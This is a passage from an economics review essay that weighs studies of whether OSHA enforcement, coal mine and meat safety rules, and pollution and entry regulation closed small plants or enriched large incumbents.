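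Even the per-worker difference in inspections did not last. In an appendix to *Predation through Regulation*, Bartel and Thomas estimated that in 1974, industries with plants twice as large had 31 percent fewer inspections per worker. By 1978 the difference was only about 5 percent, and they concluded that the asymmetry against small firms had basically disappeared. Over the same years, enforcement became more skewed against the south and west.

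The 1982 study also found that fines per inspection rose by only about a third when plant size doubled, which Bartel and Thomas read as evidence that large plants found it easier to comply. In their later study, they could not determine how much of any advantage came from cheaper compliance and how much from lighter enforcement.

OSHA now has a formal policy of fining small employers less. According to Business Insurance's *OSHA fines spike on penalty overhaul* (2017), the average fine for a serious violation in the last five months of 2016 was $5,087 overall and $10,065 for employers with more than 250 workers. The larger fine is still at most about $40 per worker, while an employer with 25 workers that paid the overall average would pay about $200 per worker. Since July 2025, small employers have been able to get 70 percent off, and in some cases over 80 percent if they also have a good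 record and fix hazards quickly, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *OSHA Slashes Penalties for Small Employers and Quick Fixers*.

Inspections have also become less common. OSHA carried out 23,531 between April and September 2025, 20 percent fewer than in the same months of 2024, according to internal statistics quoted in *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (Deffebach, Kapoor and Keller, 2026).

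### Do OSHA fines close plants?

Newer studies avoid the problem of industry averages by following individual plants. They compare plants that OSHA inspected or fined with similar plants that it did not. If enforcement raised prices across an industry, both groups would benefit, so the gain would not show up in the comparison. These studies can therefore test whether enforcement drives plants out of business, but not whether the remaining plants become more profitable.

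Watson (2025), in *Heterogeneous Effects of Regulatory Enforcement*, used confidential Census records on plants that OSHA inspected for the first time between 2000 and 2015. All the inspections were planned, not prompted by accidents or complaints. Watson paired 3,600 plants that were fined with 3,600 that were not, matching them on state, industry, inspection year and characteristics such as size, age, pay and union status. Watson then compared how the two groups changed after the inspection.

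About 1 percent of plants closed in a typical year, and the table gives the estimated change in that rate. A *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if fines had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Plants fined | Change in yearly closure rate | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.1 percentage points | 0.591 |
| $100 per worker or less | −0.5 percentage points | 0.066 |
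| More than $100 per worker | +0.7 percentage points | 0.159 |

Watson concluded that low fines help plants survive and high fines make them more likely to close. The suggested reason is that managers overlook some safety improvements that would pay for themselves, and that OSHA tends to set low fines for the hazards those improvements address. Protecting construction workers from lead, for example, may require little more than laundering their clothes, and the average fine for lead violations is $12 per worker. Protecting workers from methylene chloride, a solvent, requires expensive air filtration, and the average fine is $6,500 per worker.

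But neither closure estimate meets the usual standard, and plant size offers a simpler explanation for both. Watson did not report separate results for large and small plants, but dividing fines by the number of workers partly sorts plants by size, because a $3,000 fine is $300 per worker at a plant with ten workers and $30 at a plant with 100. The typical plant had about 9 workers among those with high fines per worker and about 37 among those with low ones.

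The matching was also less close within these two groups than in the full sample. Plants with high fines were roughly half the size of their comparison plants (9 workers against 16), while those with low fines were larger than theirs (37 against 28). Small plants generally close more often, so these size differences alone could produce both results. Comparing closures before and after the inspection does not solve the problem, because a plant has to be open to be inspected, so none of these plants could have closed beforehand. In the full sample, where fined and comparison plants were almost the same size, fined plants were about 0.5 percentage points more likely to close in the year of the inspection, but fines had no detectable effect on closures over the whole period afterwards.

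*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces, and the study found no evidence that inspections harmed sales, jobs, credit ratings or survival. A Department of Labor review of the study, published under the same title, rated the evidence as moderate because the researchers did not know the full list from which inspectors had drawn the names and had to choose the comparison group themselves.

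The same three researchers later studied a federal programme that used a lottery to decide which of the country's most hazardous workplaces to inspect. Across 13,251 workplaces, they again found no significant effect on sales, employment or survival, according to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, which funded the study. OSHA inspected only about 80 percent of the workplaces it had drawn, and 24 percent of the others within the next three years, which weakened the contrast between the groups.

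These studies provide the least evidence about very small firms, for which a fixed cost would be hardest to bear. The Californian study required its comparison workplaces to have at least ten employees, which would have excluded the typical plant that received a high fine in Watson's sample.

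## Did safety rules close small mines and meat plants?

The OSHA studies provide little evidence about very small firms. American coal mining and meat packing had thousands of them, and government records cover even sites with a handful of workers, so researchers could count how many disappeared when a new safety rule took effect. Small producers closed in both industries, and the rules probably caused some of the closures. It is harder to say how many would have closed anyway, and there is little evidence in either industry that large producers ended up richer.

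### The coal mine law of 1969

An explosion killed 78 miners at Farmington, West Virginia, in November 1968, and Congress passed the Coal Mine Health and Safety Act the following year. The Act, which made no exception for small mines, required at least four federal inspections a year at every underground mine, made fines compulsory for violations, and limited the dust that causes black lung.

Neumann and Nelson (1982), in *Safety Regulation and Firm Size*, concluded that the 1969 Act had forced some small mines to close and had contributed to a fall in productivity. Henderson (1976), in *The Economics of Safety Legislation in Underground Coal Mining*, tracked the number of mines of each size over a longer period. Until 1966, federal law had exempted mines with fewer than 15 underground workers from its main safety rules. Henderson found that the 1966 law ending this exemption eliminated many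 small mines, most of them non-union, and that the 1969 Act eliminated more. The effect of the 1969 Act is hard to isolate because the 1966 rules may have contributed to some of the closures in the early 1970s.

Coal markets were changing too. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1997), air pollution standards introduced in 1971 gave power companies a reason to burn low-sulphur coal, and the largest source was in Wyoming. Western mines were mostly large surface mines, so small underground mines in Appalachia would have lost business even without a safety law. But the 1971 standards applied only to new power stations, so they can't explain much of what happened in the first few years after the Act.

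Fuess's *An Equilibrium Market Model of the Effects of Government Safety Regulation* avoids part of this problem by looking only at underground mines. After 1969, large underground mines gained market share and small ones left the industry. In Kentucky, too, large mines expanded while some small producers closed.

### Did large mines earn more?

Henderson found that the 1969 Act significantly raised the cost of producing coal and its price. Large mines gained from the Act only if the price rose by more than their own cost per ton. Their profits in the 1970s don't show whether this happened, because expensive oil was helping to turn coal from a declining industry into a growing one.

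In Fuess's model, large mines gain from rules that require equipment, because they can use it more cheaply than small mines can, and because the price of coal rises when small mines close. Rules that require extra labour reduce large mines' profits. The 1969 Act included both kinds of rule, such as requirements for better ventilation and an examination of the mine before every shift. Fuess also found that unionised miners won higher wages without losing jobs, so workers may have received part of any gain.

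The United Mine Workers and the large unionised mines lobbied for both the 1966 and the 1969 laws. Henderson thought this made sense because the laws eliminated small non-union competitors. That may well be why the companies supported them, but a miners' union would have reason to support safety laws even if they didn't reduce competition.

### Did the Act make mining safer?

Evidence on whether the Act improved safety is mixed. The advocacy group Public Citizen, in *Five Rules That Save Workers' Lives*, says the Act quickly cut the fatality rate by 50 percent. *Underground Coal Mining Accidents and Government Enforcement of Safety Regulations* (1977) found that inspections reduced deaths and injuries but that fines made little difference. Henderson found no effect on deaths.

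The studies may disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Henderson predicted what the fatality rate would have been from 1970 to 1973 and compared that with the actual rate, to avoid crediting the Act with improvement that was already under way. But four years is a short period, so the test could have missed a real effect. Neumann and Nelson pointed out that non-fatal accidents rose after 1970, so a study that counts only deaths may overstate the benefits.

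Falling productivity also complicates the figures. If the Act cut deaths per million hours worked by 20 percent, but miners needed 25 percent more hours to produce each ton, deaths per ton would not change.

Henderson found that the 1966 law eliminated many small mines and reduced injuries somewhat. The closures may have contributed to the reduction. If small mines were more dangerous than large ones, closing them would have saved lives even if no other mine became safer. To find out, a study would need to separate the injuries avoided by closures from those avoided by improvements at the small mines that stayed open.

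### The meat rules of 1996

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) issued new rules for meat and poultry plants in July 1996, after several deadly outbreaks of food poisoning. Until then, inspectors had mostly looked for visible signs of disease on carcasses. The new rules required each plant to write a Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP) plan. The plant had to identify the points where meat could become unsafe, set a limit for each, such as a minimum cooking temperature, monitor it, keep records and correct any failures. Slaughter plants also had to test for *E. coli*, and both slaughter plants and ground meat producers had to meet *Salmonella* standards.

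Sanitation procedures and *E. coli* testing began in January 1997 for everyone. The deadline for hazard plans depended on size:

- January 1998 for large plants, with more than 500 workers
- January 1999 for small plants, with 10 to 500
- January 2000 for very small plants, with fewer than 10 workers or less than $2.5 million in yearly sales

A hazard plan is partly a fixed cost because writing one takes about as long for a small batch of sausages as for a large one. Small plants often make many products, and each may need its own plan.

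*Meat and Poultry Plants' Food Safety Investments* (Ollinger, Moore and Chandran, 2004) reports a survey of 1,725 plants, of which 996 replied. The table uses the plants that answered every cost question.

| Cost in cents per pound | Yearly cost, smallest fifth | Yearly cost, largest fifth | One-off cost, smallest fifth | One-off cost, largest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cattle slaughter | 2.3 | 0.8 | 5.5 | 0.9 |
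| Hog slaughter | 1.6 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| Poultry slaughter | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Cooked meat, no slaughter | 1.8 | 0.5 | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| Raw meat, no slaughter | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The smallest plants paid more per pound in every industry, often several times more, though the groups surveyed were small (17 of the smallest cattle plants and 27 of the largest). The 2001 survey missed plants that had already closed.

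*The Direct and Indirect Costs of Food-Safety Regulation* (Ollinger and Moore, 2009) used the same survey but accounted for other differences between plants, such as whether customers imposed their own safety standards. A plant with twice as many workers had food safety costs, as a share of sales, that were 11 percent lower in cattle slaughter and 40 percent lower in chicken slaughter. In cooked meat, size made no clear difference. Ollinger and Moore attributed more than half of the reported costs to customers' demands and plants' own choices, so the figures in the table probably overstate what the rules cost.

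### Which meat plants closed

Muth, Karns and colleagues (2002), in *Exit of Meat Slaughter Plants During Implementation of the PR/HACCP Regulations*, studied all 920 federally inspected plants that were slaughtering at least one cow, pig or other red-meat animal a week in 1996. By early 2000, 164 of them had stopped.

| Plant size | Exits, 1993–1996 | Exits, 1996–2000 | Entries, 1993–1996 | Entries, 1996–2000 |
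|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very small | 12.5% | 19.9% | 7.8% | 13.0% |
| Small | 16.4% | 17.0% | 6.6% | 6.4% |
| Large | 3.4% | 1.6% | 11.9% | 0% |

The increase in exits is smaller than it looks, because the second period was longer. If the periods lasted three and four years, the yearly exit rate rose from about 4.2 to 5.0 percent for very small plants and fell from 5.5 to 4.3 percent for small ones. Some exits were also not closures, because the count included plants that stopped slaughtering but still processed meat and plants that switched to state inspection.

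Muth and colleagues then estimated each plant's probability of exit, taking account of its age, local wages, competition and other characteristics. The estimated probability was 35 percentage points higher for a very small plant than for a large one, and 55 points higher for a small plant than for a large one. I would not rely on the size of those estimates, because the actual gaps in exit rates were only about 18 and 15 points. Only one of the 64 large plants exited, so the data contain very little information about why large plants close.

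Small plants also close more often than large ones when there is no new rule. *Exit from the meatpacking industry* (Anderson, Murray and colleagues, 1998) found that very small cattle plants were already tending to leave highly concentrated markets in the early 1990s. To show that the rules made a difference, a study has to compare how often small plants closed before and after the rules took effect.

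*Did the Pathogen Reduction and Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points Regulation* (Muth, Wohlgenant and Karns, 2007) compared plant exits before, during and after the rules were phased in. Small and very small meat plants were more likely to exit during the phase-in than before it, but less likely afterwards. This suggests that the rules brought forward some closures that were coming anyway. An owner close to retirement, for example, might have stopped a few years early rather than write a hazard plan. The rules had little effect on exits by small poultry plants during the phase-in, but may have had some later.

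Mitchell, in *Location behavior of USDA inspected meat and poultry slaughter plants*, describes a steep fall in the number of slaughter plants, especially small ones, after 2000. Both accounts could be right if few new plants opened to replace those that left. But Mitchell studied where plants locate and did not test what caused the fall.

Higher costs did not always lead to closures. *Explaining Plant Exit in the U.S. Meat and Poultry Industries* covered about 4,300 plants that processed meat without slaughtering animals, and found that size had no effect on whether they exited. Yet in the cost survey, the smallest cooked-meat plants had one-off costs per pound four times as high as the largest. Ollinger and Moore thought the effect on small plants' survival might be slight, because these plants had always had higher costs and survived by selling products that large plants did not make.

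Some small meat plants dropped products instead of closing, and a count of closed plants misses these losses. *The Impact of HACCP on Costs and Product Exit* (Hooker, Nayga and Siebert, 2002) studied this among small and very small processors. *The Real Economic Effects of a Major Food Safety Regulation* (Muth, 2002), which drew on 27 interviews, includes descriptions from people in the industry of plants that had given up ground meat, ready-to-eat products or seasonal specialities.

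### What the staggered deadlines can show

Staggered deadlines give researchers a partial comparison group. Large plants had to follow a hazard plan from 1998, small plants from 1999 and very small plants from 2000. If closures had risen in each group as its deadline arrived, the rules would be the likely cause, because a change in cattle prices is unlikely to hit the groups on the same schedule.

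The deadlines are less useful for finding out whether the rules hurt small plants more than large ones, because each plant's deadline depended on its size. Very small plants had two extra years to learn from other plants' mistakes, and economic conditions had changed by the time their deadline came. Any difference between the groups therefore mixes the effect of being small with the effect of having a later deadline. The delay was also a temporary form of tiering, which may have kept some small plants open longer. Owners had known the dates since 1996, so some may have closed well before their deadline.

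The 2002 study could not use the deadlines in this way, because it recorded only which plants were operating in 1996 and in early 2000. Its data also ended at about the time very small plants had to comply, so it would have missed any that tried to follow the rules for a year and then gave up.

### Did large meat plants earn more?

Large plants probably lost less than small ones, but there is no good evidence that they gained. The largest fifth of cattle plants produced about 90 percent of the output. The USDA Economic Research Service, which ran the cost survey, argued that the very largest plants' costs determined the price of standard products such as boxed beef. Those plants' compliance costs were so low that the price would barely rise. Small plants selling the same beef could not recover their higher costs, but large plants would not earn more profit per pound either. Large plants might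 have gained customers from plants that closed, but very small plants produced too little for this to matter much.

The people Muth interviewed similarly said that costs had risen but prices had not, because the market was too competitive for plants to pass the costs on.

Plants that already had a system for controlling hazards did have an advantage. Among larger cattle plants, those with one had one-off costs of 0.6 cents a pound, compared with 1.6 cents for the others. But they may also have faced more competition for fast-food contracts, because the chains had often required hazard plans from their suppliers and now every plant had one.

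Ollinger (2008), in *Structural Change in the Meat and Poultry Industry and the Pathogen Reduction*, used Census data from 1987 to 2002 and found that the gap in total production costs between large and small plants changed little, except in cattle slaughter. The later version, Ollinger (2011), in *Structural change in the meat and poultry industry and food safety regulations*, found that events might have favoured large cattle plants throughout the period and large chicken plants from 1997 to 2002. The cattle result is weak evidence that the 1996 rules favoured large plants, since the trend began before them. The data also had no unregulated group of plants for comparison and included only a sample of the plants with fewer than 20 workers.

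### Were the small meat plants less safe?

If the plants that closed were the dirtiest, the closures were one way the rules protected consumers. Poor sanitation made processing plants and large slaughter plants more likely to close. But Muth and colleagues' 2002 model of slaughter plants included no measure of contamination, so it cannot be used to tell whether the small plants that closed were less safe than those that stayed open.

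The Economic Research Service suggested that hazard plans might be less necessary in very small plants, where the owner often handles the meat and can supervise the cleaning directly. The manager of a large plant depends on written records. If so, very small plants needed the paperwork least but paid the most for it per pound of meat. But an owner cannot see *Salmonella* on a carcass, and small plants were less likely than large ones to do pathogen tests beyond those the rules required.

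## Did pollution rules reduce the market share of small plants?

Coal mining and meat packing are single industries, and each had other problems when its safety rules were introduced. B. Peter Pashigian studied pollution rules across American manufacturing in the years after Congress passed the Clean Air Act of 1970 and the Clean Water Act amendments of 1972. Pashigian concluded that compliance was the major reason small plants lost market share in the most polluting industries after 1972. He published the results in *The Effect of Environmental Regulation on Optimal Plant Size and Factor Shares* (1984) and summarised them for general readers in *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation*.

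Small plants lost share in those industries, and the rules probably contributed. How much the rules contributed is disputed, because small plants seem to have spent less per worker on pollution control than large ones. Pashigian did not claim to have shown that large plants became more profitable.

### Dirty and clean industries

Pashigian ranked industries by their abatement costs (what plants spend each year on controlling pollution) as a percentage of value added (sales minus the cost of materials). The 20 highest-cost industries spent 4.67 percent on average. Copper producers spent the most, at 8.7 percent, and the group also included oil refineries, paper mills, cement works and steel mills. The 20 lowest-cost industries, such as newspapers, handbags and lace, each spent less than 0.1 percent. A wider sample of 220 industries represented manufacturing in general.

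The table compares the five years after the new laws with a period before them.

| Average change | High-cost industries, 1963–67 | Wider sample, 1963–67 | High-cost industries, 1972–77 | Wider sample, 1972–77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value added per plant | +24.0% | +33.5% | +105.9% | +54.5% |
| Value added per company | +28.2% | +35.6% | +114.9% | +57.1% |
| Value added of the industry | +32.7% | +35.7% | +84.6% | +60.2% |

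From 1972 to 1977 the number of plants fell by 5.9 percent in the high-cost industries and rose in the other groups. The drop was unusual because the high-cost industries were growing fastest, and growing industries usually add plants. In the 1960s the high-cost industries had added plants faster than the rest of manufacturing.

The loss of plants explains only a small part of the doubling in value added per plant. If an industry's value added grows by 84.6 percent and no plant opens or closes, value added per plant also grows by 84.6 percent. The figures also appear to be in current dollars, and American consumer prices rose by about 45 percent over those five years. If prices rose faster for oil products and metals than for other goods, refineries and smelters would seem to have grown even if they produced no more.

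Inflation cannot explain the fall in the number of plants, but that fall was modest. The average high-cost industry had lost roughly ten plants by 1977, leaving 154. The number of companies in these industries had already been falling in the 1960s, and Pashigian accepted that regulation might not be the only reason it kept falling.

### Energy prices, market growth and OSHA

Oil prices quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, which could have closed plants in the high-cost industries regardless of pollution rules. Those industries spent 28 cents on energy for every dollar of value added, compared with 7 cents in the wider sample. Workplace safety rules from OSHA, which was created in 1970, could also have contributed.

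Pashigian therefore ran a regression on the 220 industries to estimate the effect of abatement costs while holding energy prices, market growth and OSHA regulation constant. (The journal version used data on 319 industries for 1972 to 1977, according to Becker and colleagues.) Higher abatement costs were still associated with fewer and larger plants. Energy prices had the opposite effect, since plants shrank most in the industries where energy costs had risen most relative to output. Without the oil shock, the shift towards large plants might have been greater. OSHA regulation had less effect than pollution rules, and Pashigian could not tell whether it favoured large or small plants. Bartel and Thomas had similar trouble finding an effect of plant size on profits.

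Three controls are few for comparing industries as different as steel and lace making. The years from 1972 to 1977 included a deep recession, and some heavy industries faced growing foreign competition. Anything outside the controls that hurt small plants more in dirty industries than in clean ones would look like an effect of pollution rules.

### The fall in small plants' share

To see which plants had lost market share, Pashigian divided each industry's plants into small, medium and large by number of workers, using the same size limits from 1958 onwards. The table gives each group's average market share in the 20 high-cost industries. The figures for large plants are 100% minus the shares of the other two groups.

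| Year | Small plants | Medium plants | Large plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 1963 | 27.5% | 47.6% | 24.9% |
| 1967 | 29.5% | 45.3% | 25.2% |
| 1972 | 30.2% | 42.8% | 27.0% |
| 1977 | 25.0% | 45.4% | 29.6% |
| 1977, estimated without regulation | about 32% | about 41% | about 27% |

The small group may have included plants too large to be considered small businesses, especially in steel or oil refining. Pashigian's summary describes the group as a quarter of the plants in 1958, but the table gives it exactly a quarter of the market, so the size limits were probably based on output. In most industries, the smallest plants that together produce a quarter of the output make up far more than a quarter of all plants.

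In the high-cost industries, small plants gained 5.2 percentage points of market share between 1958 and 1972 and lost all of it in the next five years. In the low-cost industries their share held almost steady until 1972 and then rose, so small plants were not declining generally. But after 1972 small plants lost share in only 12 of the 20 high-cost industries, and they also lost share in 6 of the 20 low-cost ones. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in nine.

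Pashigian also measured how widely plant sizes varied within each industry, relative to the average size. In the high-cost industries, this variation grew by 4.8 percent before regulation, then shrank by 7.7 percent from 1972 to 1977. In the low-cost industries, it shrank by 2.7 percent before regulation, then grew by 2.7 percent from 1972 to 1977. Pashigian took this as further evidence that the high-cost industries were losing their smallest plants.

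The estimate that small plants would have had a 32 percent share without regulation is harder to accept. It implies that their share would have grown by almost 2 points after 1972, although growth had slowed to 0.7 points from 1967 to 1972, after gains of 2.5 points from 1958 to 1963 and 2 points from 1963 to 1967. If their share had stayed at its 1972 level without regulation, the loss to explain would be about 5 points instead of 7.

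Large plants took only part of the market share that small plants lost. They gained 2.6 points from 1972 to 1977, after gaining 1.8 points in the previous five years. The trend changed more for medium plants, which lost 2.5 points in the earlier period and gained 2.6 in the later one.

### Did large plants make more money?

Pashigian said the study could not determine whether the rules had harmed large plants as well as small ones. It also did not establish whether the plants that remained in polluting industries now earned a higher return on capital, which Pashigian called a subject for another study.

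A rough calculation shows why market shares alone cannot establish whether large plants came out ahead. Pashigian estimates that regulation raised large plants' share from about 27 to 30 percent, which means about 11 percent more sales if the total market stayed the same size. A large plant with $100 million of value added would then have $111 million. It would spend about $5.2 million a year on pollution control at the average rate for the high-cost industries. With prices unchanged, it would come out ahead only if it kept nearly half of the extra $11 million as profit. A refinery with idle equipment might manage that, but a plant that had to hire workers and buy machines to expand probably would not. A gain would be much more likely if the price of the plant's product rose.

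Payroll as a share of value added fell by 12.2 percent in the high-cost industries between 1972 and 1977, and by 6.6 percent in the wider sample, so a larger share went to the owners of capital. Pashigian suggested two explanations. Some of the increase may have been extra profit, because the EPA's stricter standards for new plants protected existing ones from competition. But pollution control takes a lot of equipment, and the owners' larger share may only have paid for that. The payroll figures don't show how much each contributed.

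Pashigian expected owners of large plants to oppose any special treatment for small ones. Like the cotton mill owners, they would have had reason to do so even if the rules had cost them money overall.

### Evans's cost figures

David Evans, who had argued alongside William Brock for lighter rules for small firms, found that small plants usually spent less on pollution control than large ones. One would expect the opposite if small plants lost share because pollution control was more expensive for them. Evans made his case against Pashigian in *The Differential Effect of Regulation across Plant Size* (1986), and the journal printed Pashigian's *Reply to Evans* (1986) directly after it.

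Evans objected, among other things, that Pashigian had relied on industry-wide data. According to Becker and colleagues, Evans obtained more detailed Census figures for 1978 to 1981 on the average yearly cost per employee of running pollution controls. These figures separated plants by size (fewer than 100 workers, 100 to 499, and 500 or more) and by whether their company had one plant or several. In 375 of 403 industries, the cost per employee tended to rise with plant size, and in 214 of them the pattern was statistically significant.

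Cost per employee can mislead, because large plants often have more machinery and produce more per worker. Suppose a small plant spends $1,000 per worker on pollution control and sells $100,000 of goods per worker, while a large one spends $1,500 and sells $200,000. The large plant spends 50 percent more per worker but 25 percent less per dollar of sales, which is the measure that matters for competition. This does not refute Evans's finding, because Becker and colleagues later found from plant-level records that spending per dollar of output also rose with size.

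### How small plants could spend less and still lose share

Pashigian measured what happened to small plants, and Evans measured what they spent. Both could be right, for several reasons.

Evans's figures begin in 1978, the year after Pashigian's end, so they leave out any plant that had closed by then. Suppose an industry has ten small plants of equal size. To comply with a rule, four would have to spend $3,000 per worker and six would have to spend $500, an average of $1,500. Large plants would spend $1,000. If the rule drives the four plants with the highest costs out of business, a survey of the remaining plants will show small plants spending half as much per worker as large ones.

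A survey also misses plants that never opened. Pashigian thought small plants had been actively entering the high-cost industries before 1972, and stricter standards for new plants may have discouraged others from opening. Becker and colleagues acknowledged this possibility, even though they found no cost disadvantage for small plants already in business.

A lower cost can also do more damage to a plant that has less to spare. A workshop that earns $300 per worker cannot pay $400 per worker for pollution control for long, while a factory that earns $2,000 per worker can pay $1,000 and stay open. The factory then gains the workshop's customers, despite paying more per worker.

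Finally, plants' reported spending on pollution control may understate the full cost. Becker and Henderson (2001), in *Costs of Air Quality Regulation*, estimated how much air pollution rules raised total production costs at chemical and plastics plants. The increase was arguably larger than the pollution spending the plants reported, and it was greatest for young plants. But unreported costs would overturn Evans's result only if they were larger for small plants than for large ones, and Becker and Henderson studied only plants owned by companies with several plants.

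Evans's figures weaken the simplest version of Pashigian's argument, in which small plants lost share because each paid more to comply, but they do not show that small plants were unharmed. To measure how much of the lost share was due to the rules, researchers would need records of individual plants from before the laws, including plants that later closed, and would have to compare places with strict rules to places with less strict ones.

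### Later evidence on plant size

Becker and Henderson had records of that kind, although for a later rule. Each year since 1978, the government has classified every county by whether its air meets the national standard for ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Plants in counties that fail face much stricter requirements than similar plants elsewhere. Becker and Henderson could so compare plants in the same industry under strict and lenient rules, and adjust for differences between the counties that predated the rules.

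Becker and Henderson's results give only limited support to the idea that regulation makes plants larger. New plants in the strict counties started out 25 to 70 percent larger than new plants elsewhere, measured by sales and employment, but the difference had disappeared after ten years. Every expansion in a strict county could require months of negotiation with regulators over equipment and emission limits, and companies seem to have responded by building more of the plant at the start and expanding less later. Becker and Henderson also found signs that the rules kept some plants smaller, perhaps because local regulators concentrated on large plants.

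Millimet (2003), in *Environmental Abatement Costs and Establishment Size*, found that pollution rules could increase or decrease plant size. When an industry was spending relatively heavily on pollution control nationwide, its plants were larger in states with higher abatement costs. But stricter rules in one state made its plants smaller when similar plants in other states were spending little.

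One possible reason is that a company can build its large plants in a more lenient state if there is one, but can't avoid rules that are costly everywhere. The industries in which Pashigian found small plants losing share faced high costs under national laws, so they fit the second case. Millimet's result therefore makes Pashigian's finding more plausible for the 1970s, but it gives no reason to expect a strict rule in a single state to have the same effect.

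## Do strict rules keep new firms out?

Pashigian suspected that pollution rules had also discouraged new plants from opening. This needs a separate test, because a rule that harms no existing small firm can still protect incumbents by making it more expensive to start a new one.

Suppose a company expects a new factory to earn profits worth $105 million in today's money, and the factory costs $100 million to build. If the government requires an $8 million environmental review before construction, the company will drop the plan. The factories already in the area don't have to pay for a review, and they keep the customers the new one would have taken. Small existing factories benefit as well as large ones, so a researcher who compared how many of each survived might see no effect.

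The $8 million is a sunk cost, meaning the company cannot recover it if the factory later closes. Incumbents opened before the requirement existed, so only their potential competitors have to pay it.

### Stricter standards for new plants

American air pollution law requires existing plants in counties that fail the national air quality standards to install "reasonably available" controls. A new plant there must reach the lowest achievable emission rate, go through a long review before construction, and obtain an offset (a cut in pollution somewhere else) for every ton it will emit.

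Congress also tightened the standards for new plants in cleaner counties. IZA World of Labor's *Environmental regulations and business decisions*, a review of economic research, says that legislators' votes on those standards depended more on their constituents' economic interests than on their own environmental views. The standards mainly benefited industrial and coal-mining companies in the East, which would otherwise have been at a disadvantage against new plants in cleaner areas.

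Becker and Henderson studied plant records from 1963 to 1992 in *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries*. They found that in counties that failed the ozone standard, 26 to 45 percent fewer new plants opened in polluting industries, and existing plants survived longer.

These figures probably overstate the effect on entry nationwide, because a company that avoids one county can build in another. Suppose 100 plants would have opened in each of two counties, but one county adopts strict rules and 20 of its plants open in the other instead. The strict county then gets 80 new plants, a third fewer than the other county's 120, even though the total is still 200.

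Longer survival does not prove higher profits either. An owner may keep an old plant running because a replacement would lose the exemption. If a modern plant would save $2 million a year in fuel but need $3 million a year in extra pollution controls, the owner will keep the old one. The owner is then worse off than if the old standard had applied to both plants.

Grandfathering protected old plants, but it did not favour large companies among newcomers. Becker and Henderson found that regulators were stricter with bigger plants, so the rules discouraged entry most in industries where plants were large. New activity shifted towards single-plant companies.

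### Cement and the 1990 Clean Air Act Amendments

*The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry* (Ryan, 2012) provides the best evidence that a barrier to entry made incumbents richer. It covers cement, which is so heavy and cheap that producers ship more than 80 percent of it less than 200 miles, so Ryan treated the United States as 27 regional markets. The median market had only four firms, so few that gaining or losing one could affect the price.

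The 1990 Amendments to the Clean Air Act imposed two costs on cement companies almost immediately. Every plant needed an operating permit, which required new monitoring equipment and regular reports. The industry expected this to cost $5 million to $10 million. New plants also had to pass an environmental certification, which added another $5 million to $10 million to the cost of building one. The EPA took 12 years to finalise emission limits for the newly regulated pollutants, so the cost of making a ton of cement did not change in the meantime.

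Ryan's data, which cover 1980 to 1998, include 15 entries before 1990 and four afterwards. To find out how much more expensive entry had become, Ryan could not simply look up the cost, since companies that decide against building a plant publish no accounts of it. The study inferred the cost from companies' behaviour, in two steps:

1. Describe what companies did. Ryan estimated how their output, investment, entry and exit depended on their own capacity and their rivals', and whether entry and exit became less likely after 1990.
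2. Find the costs that would make this behaviour sensible. Ryan assumed that each company maximised its profits given what its rivals were doing, and searched for the costs at which no company could have done better by acting differently.

With those costs, Ryan could simulate what a new plant would earn in any market and compare that with how often companies entered. Suppose a new plant would be worth $50 million in a certain kind of market, and a potential entrant builds one 10 percent of the time. Then the cost of entry must be below $50 million in about one case in ten. Repeating this for markets with more or less existing capacity gives the whole range of entry costs.

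The average sunk cost of entry rose by 22 percent, from about $183 million to $223 million. A potential entrant's chance of getting in for less than $50 million fell from 9.6 to 3.8 percent. Other costs, such as those of expanding a plant, did not change detectably.

Ryan then simulated 200 years of a typical market, once with the old entry costs and once with the new ones. He made this comparison for a market that began with two existing firms and two potential entrants, and for one that began with four potential entrants and no existing firms. The table gives the effect of the higher entry costs, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could be due to chance.

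| Effect of higher entry costs | Two existing firms | No existing firms |
|---|---|---|
| Years with four active firms | from 132 to 78 | from 136 to 84 |
| Price per ton | +$1.44 (0.85) | +$1.47 (1.14) |
| Buyers' net benefit | −$63 million (33) | −$66 million (58) |
| Profit of the larger existing firm, or of one potential entrant | +$33 million (19) | −$12 million (12) |
| Total for buyers and producers | −$30 million (18) | −$120 million (49) |

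The larger existing firm gained $33 million, or about 6 percent of its profits. Even after paying $10 million for an operating permit, it would be $23 million better off than without the Amendments. An ordinary compliance study would have counted only the cost of the permit and shown a loss.

The gain went to firms already in the market when the rule arrived. Firms that entered later expected fewer rivals, so they were willing to pay the higher entry cost, but paying it used up the extra profit.

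Ryan multiplied the $30 million loss by 27 markets and put the national cost at $810 million or more. The study's upper figure of $3.2 billion is for a case in which the whole industry had to start again from nothing, which Ryan did not consider realistic. Neither figure includes the benefits of cleaner air.

The estimated gain to incumbents has a standard error of $19 million, so the usual tests cannot rule out that the larger firm gained nothing. Certification was supposed to cost $5 million to $10 million, but the estimated cost of entry rose by roughly $40 million. Ryan's method counts anything that discouraged entry after 1990 as a cost of entry, and there was no unregulated cement industry to compare with. Companies may have held off entering because they did not know how strict the coming emission limits would be, although Ryan assumes in the model that they expected no further changes.

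Exits fell too, from 51 before 1990 to six afterwards. The 1980s may have been a more turbulent decade, with more closed plants for newcomers to replace. Ryan accounted for rivals' capacity, which should deal with part of this problem, but with only 19 entries it is hard to separate the rule's effect from everything else that changed.

### New small firms in polluting industries

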